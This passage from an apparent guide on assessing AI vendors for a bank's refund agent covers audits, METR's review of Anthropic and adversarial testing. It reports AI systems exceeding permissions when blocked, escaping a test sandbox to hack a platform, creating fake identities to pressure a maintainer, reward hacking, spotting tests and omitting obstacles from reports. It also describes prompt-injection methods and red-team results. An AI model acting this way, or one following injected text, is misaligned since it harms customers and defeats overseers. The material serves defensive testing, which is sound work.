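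The document should also include claims from outside the card if the bank's product team relied on them. OpenAI says on its launch page for Astra that the model can update customer records in a CRM, the software a company uses to track its dealings with customers. The bank's CRM has its own fields, permissions and quirks, so the test for this claim is to run a batch of updates in a copy of that system and check for changes nobody requested.

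The reviewer should add rows for what the developer left out. If a tenth of the bank's customers write in Spanish and the card has no results for customer service in Spanish, the reviewer adds a row with the first column blank and a test in the last. Each row also needs the date of the card, the exact model version, the result and the name of the person who has to act on it. When the bank moves to a newer model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the reviewer has to check each claim against the new card, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

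## What certificates and outside evaluations of the vendor establish

The developer writes its own model card, so a careful buyer also looks for outside evidence. Most vendors can supply attestations, which are statements by the vendor, or by an auditor it hired, that certain facts or controls hold. The attestations that buyers of AI services see most often are the SOC 2 report and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which both concern how the vendor runs its business. A few specialist organisations also examine frontier developers directly, sometimes with access to internal data, mainly to inform the public about severe risks.

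### What a SOC 2 Type II report examines

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines SOC 2, a type of report on a service company's controls. The vendor pays an independent accounting firm to produce the report. The accountants always examine security. The vendor decides whether they also examine availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

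The vendor's managers first describe the system, including its products, the suppliers it relies on, what the company has promised its customers and the controls it uses to keep those promises. The auditor then judges whether the controls would work if staff followed them. A Type I report stops there and applies to a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed the controls over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 of the 400 people who left the company that year and check how quickly each lost access to customer data. The report lists the tests and any failures, which auditors call exceptions. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite several exceptions, so a buyer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

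A buyer should also read the list of "complementary user entity controls", the controls that the vendor assumes its customers operate. For the bank with the customer-service agent, these would probably include protecting the keys that give access to the model, removing employees' access when they leave, and choosing how long the vendor keeps conversations. If a bank employee posts a key on a public website, a stranger can use the bank's account even though all the vendor's controls are working as described.

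The report may leave out suppliers too. Under the "carve-out" method, the vendor names a supplier, such as the company that runs its data centres, but the auditor does not test that supplier's controls. The customer-service bank buys its model through a cloud provider, so it needs the cloud provider's report and has to check that the report covers the AI service and region it uses. The model developer's report may cover only the developer's own interface, which the bank does not use.

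An audit report can also be out of date. If the audit period ended on 31 March and the bank reads the report in December, the auditor's tests don't cover the last eight months. Vendors often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but they write the letter themselves.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and what to tell users. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

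The organisation pays a certification body to audit it. The auditors first review its documents, then interview staff and check records to see whether people do what the documents require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. Customers usually see only the certificate, which is a page or two long and states which activities it covers. They don't get the detailed test results found in a SOC 2 report, so the statement of applicability is worth asking for.

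Under the standard, an organisation should decide which responsibilities belong to it, to its suppliers and to its customers. The vendor's certificate covers only the vendor's part, so it doesn't cover the bank's fee schedule, its refund tool or its instructions to the agent.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report. OpenAI offers a SOC 2 Type II report for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have both the certificate and the report for some of their AI services. Scopes change and certificates can lapse, so a buyer should get the current documents from the vendor's online trust portal and check that they cover the service named in the contract.

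### Why neither shows how the model behaves

A SOC 2 auditor measures a vendor's controls against the promises the vendor has made, and no vendor promises that its model will quote a particular bank's fees correctly. If the bank's agent starts telling customers that a $35 overdraft fee is $25, the vendor's staff may still have the right access, its backups may run every night, and its engineers may have approved every software change. Even an audit of processing integrity is more likely to establish that requests reach the model and answers come back intact than that the answers are true.

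An ISO/IEC 42001 audit comes closer to checking how well the model works, because the standard requires the organisation to test its AI systems and keep records. But the organisation chooses the tests and the pass marks. A developer whose model gets one fee in 50 wrong could still hold a valid certificate if the developer had decided such errors were acceptable or had never considered them.

These documents are only as reliable as the auditors who issue them. In March 2026 an anonymous post on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for its customers' SOC 2 reports and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. A buyer cannot settle a dispute like that, but it can check that the accounting firm has a licence and has passed its profession's peer review.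 It can also look for details in the report that could only apply to this vendor, because a system description that would fit any software company is a bad sign.

### Outside evaluators of frontier developers

Specialist frontier AI evaluators examine the models as well as the paperwork. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. In some of this work, the testers saw internal documents and the models' written reasoning.

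Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Developers often left evaluators' methods, and sometimes their names, out of system cards. Most assessments were one-off, and companies frequently changed their systems afterwards without letting evaluators reassess them.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had some of the deepest access of any outside evaluator, but its reviews vary widely in what they involve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

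A review does not imply approval either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. A vendor could still truthfully tell a customer that METR had reviewed the report, so the customer should ask for the review itself.

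### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

METR's most extensive work at Anthropic concerned how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI) that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

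METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and records of how much Anthropic's employees use AI. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

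The part of the analysis that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. METR plotted Anthropic's models on this index over time and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

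In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The conclusion also rests on evidence the public cannot see. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

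The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier ones, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied, as Rodriguez reports, that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may well be right, but readers outside METR and Anthropic cannot check it.

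METR also compared the August report with the private version, which is the part of its work most relevant to a buyer. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

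In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later stated, in a November filing for its stock-market listing, that it had crossed the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from its next models.

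Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of submitting a full report of about 100 pages. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

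Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

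METR took no payment for the work, which removes one common conflict of interest, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and other pressures remained. Bot Mutiny notes that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

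This gives the bank a documented case in which a developer's public wording was more reassuring than its private analysis, and in which an evaluator needed internal access to find that out. None of this helps the bank estimate how often its agent misquotes a fee. If models really are improving twice as fast, developers may replace them more often, and the bank's own test results would then go out of date sooner.

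### Proposals for standing audits

METR's assessment depended on an invitation. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, wants such outside scrutiny to become routine. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January to promote independent audits of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published the same month, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an auditor saw and what the auditor had to take on trust.

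| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors would get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through its interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, safety documents, incident records and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
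| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. The proposal sets level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January, it described level 1 as achievable immediately, level 2 as achievable by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 as still needing research.

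The upper levels exist because a company might try to deceive its auditors. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. An AI developer could similarly show auditors a safer system than the one it sells.

At level 2, auditors would start to guard against such a switch by building a statistical signature of the model they examined and comparing it with the model the developer is serving. Without this check, the customer-service bank has little reason to assume that an evaluator's findings apply to the version it is using. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because even an accurate audit of a well-run flagship model could mislead buyers if the developer's other products had weaker safeguards or if engineers loosened a filter soon after the audit.

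Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry conditions, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and to lapse when a condition no longer holds. But auditors and companies have not yet agreed how large a change to a model should trigger a new audit. A SOC 2 report does not lapse in this way, because it describes a past period.

The proposal covers companies that develop frontier models, not those that only deploy them. Its list of risks includes unreliable performance, but it focuses on failures that could cause large-scale harm. If a developer had passed a level 2 audit, a bank buying its model would know more about the developer's safety practices but would still have to test whether the agent can do the bank's work, such as reading a fee schedule.

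### How far a buyer should rely on attestations

One reason to rely on outside auditors is their access to the vendor's premises, staff and records. A bank could send a model a million questions without learning whether the vendor's engineers can read customers' conversations, whether deleted data is really gone, or whether someone could steal the weights. An auditor can investigate such questions by, for example, asking for the access logs. Without an auditor's attestation, the bank would realistically have to take the vendor's word.

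Specialist evaluators can also find faults that customers would not think to look for. METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A bank testing a refund agent would be unlikely to set up such a test.

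Cost is another good argument for a shared audit. If a level 1 audit costs $600,000 and the developer has 5,000 business customers, that is $120 per customer, which would not pay for a day of a skilled tester's time. If all 5,000 tried to inspect the developer themselves, they would mostly repeat one another's work, and giving so many outsiders access to sensitive systems would create a security problem.

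Most firms also lack the skills to test a model well. A small insurer may employ no one who can design an attack on a language model or judge whether a safety test is any good. If it tests badly and finds nothing, it will believe it has checked the model, and may be worse off than if it had relied on a competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a firm that builds on a frontier model can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They also expect audits to help firms show afterwards that they took reasonable care, and to inform insurers about a risk that some of them now exclude from their policies.

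These arguments are strong for the vendor's security and internal conduct, but they do not apply to the model's performance on the buyer's task. An auditor can serve thousands of customers at once only by examining what they have in common. The customer-service bank does not share its fee schedule, refund rules or Spanish-speaking customers with the other 4,999, so no auditor will have tested the model on them.

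In SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 work, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. This is a reason for doubt, but a weaker one than it first appears, because accountants have long worked this way and have professional rules to follow and reputations to protect. Still, Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so specialist AI auditors will find that dependence hard to avoid. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes the financial tie, but the evaluator still depends on the company for access.

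The age of a finding matters more for AI than for most services. A year-old finding that a vendor checks its employees' backgrounds is probably still true, but one about how a model responds to attacks concerns a model that the vendor has probably replaced. Redaction causes the most trouble when the missing evidence supports the conclusion the buyer wants to use, as with METR's figure for Anthropic.

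A bank can add attestations to the challenge document it built from the system card. For each one, the reviewer records the exact service covered, the period, who paid, what the auditor could see, what the vendor removed before publication and which controls the bank has to operate itself. A SOC 2 report with no exceptions on access to customer data might close the row on who can read the bank's stored conversations, if it is recent and covers the right service, but it should not close any row about what the agent tells customers. If the vendor offers a certificate in answer to a question about whether the agent quotes wrong fees, the reviewer should leave that row open and schedule a test.

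## Adversarial testing of the firm's own system

A certificate cannot show whether the customer-service agent will pay out money it shouldn't, so the bank has to try to make the agent do it. This is a boundary test, which attacks or stresses the firm's whole system from outside, including the prompts, data, tools, filters and staff around the model. To run it, the bank needs a copy of its own system and people who are good at misusing it.

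### Why the bank should test the whole system

Customers and fraudsters deal only with the assembled system, which can be much safer or much less safe than the model inside it. A bug in the refund tool can cause overpayments even if the model resists almost every attack, and a model that is easily fooled may do little damage if the tool blocks the payment. The bank can also fix the flaws it finds, for example by stopping the refund tool from acting on a false claim of authority.

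Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing each component separately misses harms that arise when components combine. They describe a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The language model responds to that classification, and a passing remark about stress ends in a formal report, even though each component might have passed its own test. They also warn that testing only the finished application can reveal a failure but not its cause, so the bank should log what passes between its layers as well as the final reply.

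### From forbidden outcomes to scenarios

The team starts by writing down what must never happen, in terms someone can check in the records. For the refund agent, the list might include exceeding the existing limits on the size or number of refunds, issuing a refund with no matching fee in the ledger, and sending a message that contains data from another customer's account. The team also needs to list outcomes that must happen, such as a refund for a customer whom the bank wrongly charged, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would pass. The reviewer and the product team should agree on what counts as a pass before they see any results.

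Next, the team lists who could cause each outcome and how they would reach the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the user's messages, the results that tools return, the agent's memory and messages from other agents as channels to test. Applied to the bank, with ordinary accidents added, the list looks like this:

| Who | Channel | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, or a thief with a stolen login | Chat messages, in one turn or many | The agent accepts a false claim that a supervisor approved a refund |
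| An outsider who sends the customer money | The payment reference | Text in the reference triggers a refund or reveals a balance |
| Anyone who can supply a document | Uploaded letters and emails | The agent treats a sentence in the letter as an instruction |
| The same customer in an earlier chat | Saved notes | A false note about special status affects later conversations |
| Another supplier's agent | Messages between agents | A compromised fraud-checking agent reports that an account is clear |
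| A bank employee | The fee schedule and system prompt | An old schedule stays in the folder that the agent reads |
| Nobody in particular | Ordinary use | A tool times out and the agent guesses |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends judging whole sequences of actions, since steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm. For example, changing a customer's address and posting a replacement card may each be proper, but an agent that does both in one conversation could give a thief access to the account.

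The team then writes a scenario for each combination of person, channel and outcome. Each one specifies the starting records, the agent's normal task, what the attacker controls, the outcome the attacker wants and the record that will show whether it happened. The attacker's goal should be close to the agent's normal work, because an agent that would never order a gun might still waive a fee improperly.

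### The main kinds of failure

Prompt injection can come from the person in the chat, who may claim to work for the bank or spend 20 messages building up a false story. It can also come from text planted in a document, which is usually the harder problem because the agent has to read documents to do its job and the customer may never notice the planted text. According to OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those in outside content, so about one in 35 of the latter got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

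Data leakage means information reaches someone who has no right to it. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract a company's data without the victim doing anything. To test for leaks, the bank can put invented account numbers in the records of test customers, then search every outgoing message, web link and tool call for those numbers. The search should cover more than the chat window, because an agent can leak an account number in a web request that no customer sees.

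Even without an attacker, an agent may exceed its permissions when it tries to get around an obstacle, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests. To test for this, the bank can make the refund tool return an access-denied error and watch whether the agent stops, asks for help or tries to credit the account through another tool.

People who mean no harm are often the first to use a system outside its approved purpose. A customer may ask the fee agent which mortgage to choose, or branch staff may discover that it writes decent credit memos. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework for examiners includes "scope drift", the gradual spread of a system into new uses. Testers can ask the agent for services it shouldn't offer, but the bank also has to read the logs of real use, because testers won't think of everything customers ask for.

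Harmful errors that involve no attacker are probably the most common failures. For example, the agent might quote an abolished fee, refund the wrong one of two similar charges, or tell a customer that money is on its way when the payment tool has failed. Test scenarios should include customers who write badly, change their minds, have two accounts or have just lost a spouse. The complaints department can supply scenarios, since it already has a long list of such errors.

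### Running and grading the tests

The test copy should match production in everything that could affect the result, including the dated model version, the cloud region, the system prompt, the filters and the tools. The customers and their money are fictional, and the team restores the ledger after each run so that one test can't affect the next. The model's answers vary, so each scenario needs several runs.

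The firm also has to isolate the copy from real payment systems, real email addresses and the open internet. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment unnoticed and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A refund agent is unlikely to do anything like that, but it could easily email a real customer about a refund that doesn't exist.

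Agents sometimes pass tests by using information that a realistic setting would not offer, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. The bank would create this problem if it left the expected answers in a folder the agent can search. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A customer named "Test User 1" with a balance of exactly $1,000 is an obvious clue, so names, balances and spelling mistakes should resemble those of the bank's real customers.

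The team grades each run by comparing the records before and after it. The test fails if the ledger, the customer file or the outgoing mail has changed in a way the scenario doesn't allow, however sensible the agent's reply sounds, because an attack may not show in the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, an assistant that summarised urgent emails marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary. The organisers used software to check which actions the agents had taken, and a language model to grade most of the replies.

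The records need protection from the agent too. Cogent's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, a security vendor's blog post, points out that an agent with write access to the record of its own work controls what the record contains. The refund agent should therefore have no permission to edit the ledger directly or to alter its logs. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is another reason not to grade an agent on its own account. Misquoted fees are an exception to grading by records, because the harm is in the reply itself. A grader has to compare the reply with the fee schedule and will sometimes make mistakes.

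When a test fails, the log should record how far the attack got. Suppose a payment reference contains a false instruction, the content filter lets it through, the model requests a refund, the tool pays it and the monitoring software raises no alert. The bank could intervene at any of those four layers. Replaying the case with one layer changed at a time shows which changes matter. As with the refund limit, a fix in ordinary code is generally better than another instruction in the system prompt.

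The team then retests with the original attack, with attacks that use other techniques, and with honest customers. Repeating only the original attack can mislead. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test which omits a technique can overstate a system's resistance, even if it varies the other techniques cleverly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks they already knew were weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection fell for attacks on 19 tasks, and the other on 11. The researchers suspect that much of the larger collection was a few tricks in different words. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in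 three of the researchers' four setups. A tester's report should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks.

The retest should include honest customers because a defence can ruin the service. Help Net Security reports that one detection tool blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method, but the agent it protected completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time when under attack. A bank that installed such a filter might be well protected from refund fraud but anger thousands of customers by failing to complete their requests.

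Human safeguards need testing as well. If staff approve unusual refunds, the team can mix ten bad requests into a normal day's queue and count how many of them staff approve. Steptoe's lawyers note that the OCC is interested in whether such staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches among the framework's themes, and the team can time how long it takes to find and use the bank's own. At 10,000 conversations a day, roughly 140 more would start if that took 20 minutes.

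### The refund example worked through

Suppose testers try 200 times to get a $950 refund from the agent. The test customer has paid one $35 overdraft fee, which the bank charged correctly, so no refund is due. The model requests the $950 refund in 12 of the 200 attempts. The testers repeat the exercise with progressively stricter designs, and this example keeps the count at 12 for each to simplify the arithmetic.

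| Limits in place | What happens after the model asks for $950 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| $200 limit in the system prompt only | The tool pays all 12 requests | $11,400 |
| $200 limit in the refund tool | The tool rejects all 12. In 9 cases the model asks for $200 instead, and the tool pays | $1,800 |
| The tool also refuses to pay more than the fee in the ledger | The tool rejects the larger amounts. In 9 cases the model settles for $35 | $315 |
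| After any rejection, the tool also sends further requests to staff | Staff see all 9 new requests | Nothing, unless staff approve |

The attacker fools the model 6% of the time in every row. A test that measured only that rate would score all four designs the same, although the bank loses $11,400 with one and possibly nothing with another. The $200 limit greatly reduces the loss, but the bank still pays refunds it doesn't owe, because the limit restricts the size of a refund and not who is eligible for one.

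The testers should also attack the tool's rules. Two requests in the same second may both pass a check for earlier refunds that month. A fraudster with 300 accounts could take $60,000 in a month without breaking either the $200 limit or the monthly rule. A daily ceiling on total refunds would slow him down, but he might reach it by nine in the morning and leave no refunds for honest customers, so the testers should find out what the agent tells customers once the ceiling is reached.

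The agent can still promise $950 even if the tool has a limit. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The test should flag false promises in the replies even when no money is paid.

OpenAI ran a similar test on a real system. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its models. The company gave the attacker a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and let it practise on a simulated copy. The attacker then used its attacks on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

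The system allowed no price below $0.50, and that limit held even though the agent was fooled. But the limit was too low, since selling a $100 item for $0.50 loses at least $99.50. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented most of that loss. Preventing the cancelled order would have required a check that the request came from the customer who placed the order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still in testing in July.

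### What large public tests have found

The largest body of public evidence comes from competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes totalling $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 policy violations. In one example, a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and experts could review appeals.

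Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These results are a reason to spend at least as much effort testing the refund agent with payment references and uploaded letters as with rude or devious customers.

These percentages depend on what the organisers counted as one try. Dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper's overall rate is 12.7%. In its own summary of the competition, Gray Swan divides successes by chats and gets 6.49% for the worst of the 22 models, well below the paper's average for all of them. Comparing one model's figure from the summary with another's from the paper would therefore be meaningless.

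Dziemian and colleagues' competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, focused on attacks hidden in outside content. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so attackers did not run out of ideas. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

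The headline rates count only attacks that succeeded and stayed hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and about half of those also met the concealment requirements for the final reply. A bank loses the same $200 whether or not the agent mentions it, so the higher figure is the relevant one for many purposes.

In other respects the competition was easier for attackers than real life. They had only one turn, but they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real deployments. Human testers' skill also limits how many successful attacks they find. When OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios for its automated attacker, GPT-Red, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human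 testers did so in 13%.

All these models are now old. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, tests current ones on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or cheating, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates over 25 scenarios from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be "very close to 0%", because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

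The tracker ranks models differently on prompt injection than on cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A firm that chose its model from the cheating results alone could badly misjudge its resistance to injection.

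*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, PromptArmor, tests injection in longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Lower scores are better, and the results were 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Gemini models did well and Kimi did badly on both companies' tests, and that consistency is reassuring. The tests rank Carbon and Argon in opposite orders, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference shouldn't matter to the bank.

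### What a model's score means for a particular system

Model-level results help a firm choose which models to test. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that every model in the 2026 competition failed at least once, but failure rates differed sharply and did not simply follow capability. If two models write equally good replies but injections succeed 25 times as often against one, the bank should probably drop that one before spending money on its own tests.

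Testers can also use the scores to decide which attacks to try. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models and found that those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Testers who practise only on a cheap, weak model may therefore see their attacks fail on the bank's stronger model and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

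The bank's agent could fail more or less often than a benchmark score suggests, because a careless system prompt could make a strong model easy to fool and a good refund tool could make a weak one fairly harmless. Gray Swan's benchmark has to give models opportunities to cheat, so its 62.8% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't show how often the model would cheat in refund conversations. The bank can create such an opportunity by switching off the fee lookup, and then check whether the agent admits that it can't answer. If managers reward the agent for closing complaints, testers should also check whether it closes them without resolving them.

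The number of successful attacks depends as much on how many the agent faces as on the rate at which they succeed. Suppose 20 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations contain a serious attack. If 0.5% of those attacks succeed, the bank would see an average of one successful attack every ten days, and at 8.5% it would see 17 in the same period. Whether either number is tolerable depends on what the agent can do after an attack succeeds, which a public benchmark doesn't measure. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own data and call for defences in the surrounding system, such as restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the decisions that control it.

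### Who should run the tests

The people who built the agent know where it is weak, but they tend to test the uses they had in mind. They should help write scenarios and leave the final testing to people who report to someone else. Those testers need access to the logs and the refund tool's code, enough time, and the right to record findings that the product team cannot edit. For the refund agent, the bank's own security team might test before each release and an outside firm once a year.

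Like a launch bonus, a fee per successful attack can distort the work, because it rewards a tester for submitting the same trick 50 times. It is better to pay for distinct failures with evidence of harm in the records. The bank could also hire testers with very different backgrounds, such as a fraud investigator and a former call-centre worker, since many attacks on a refund agent are old confidence tricks.

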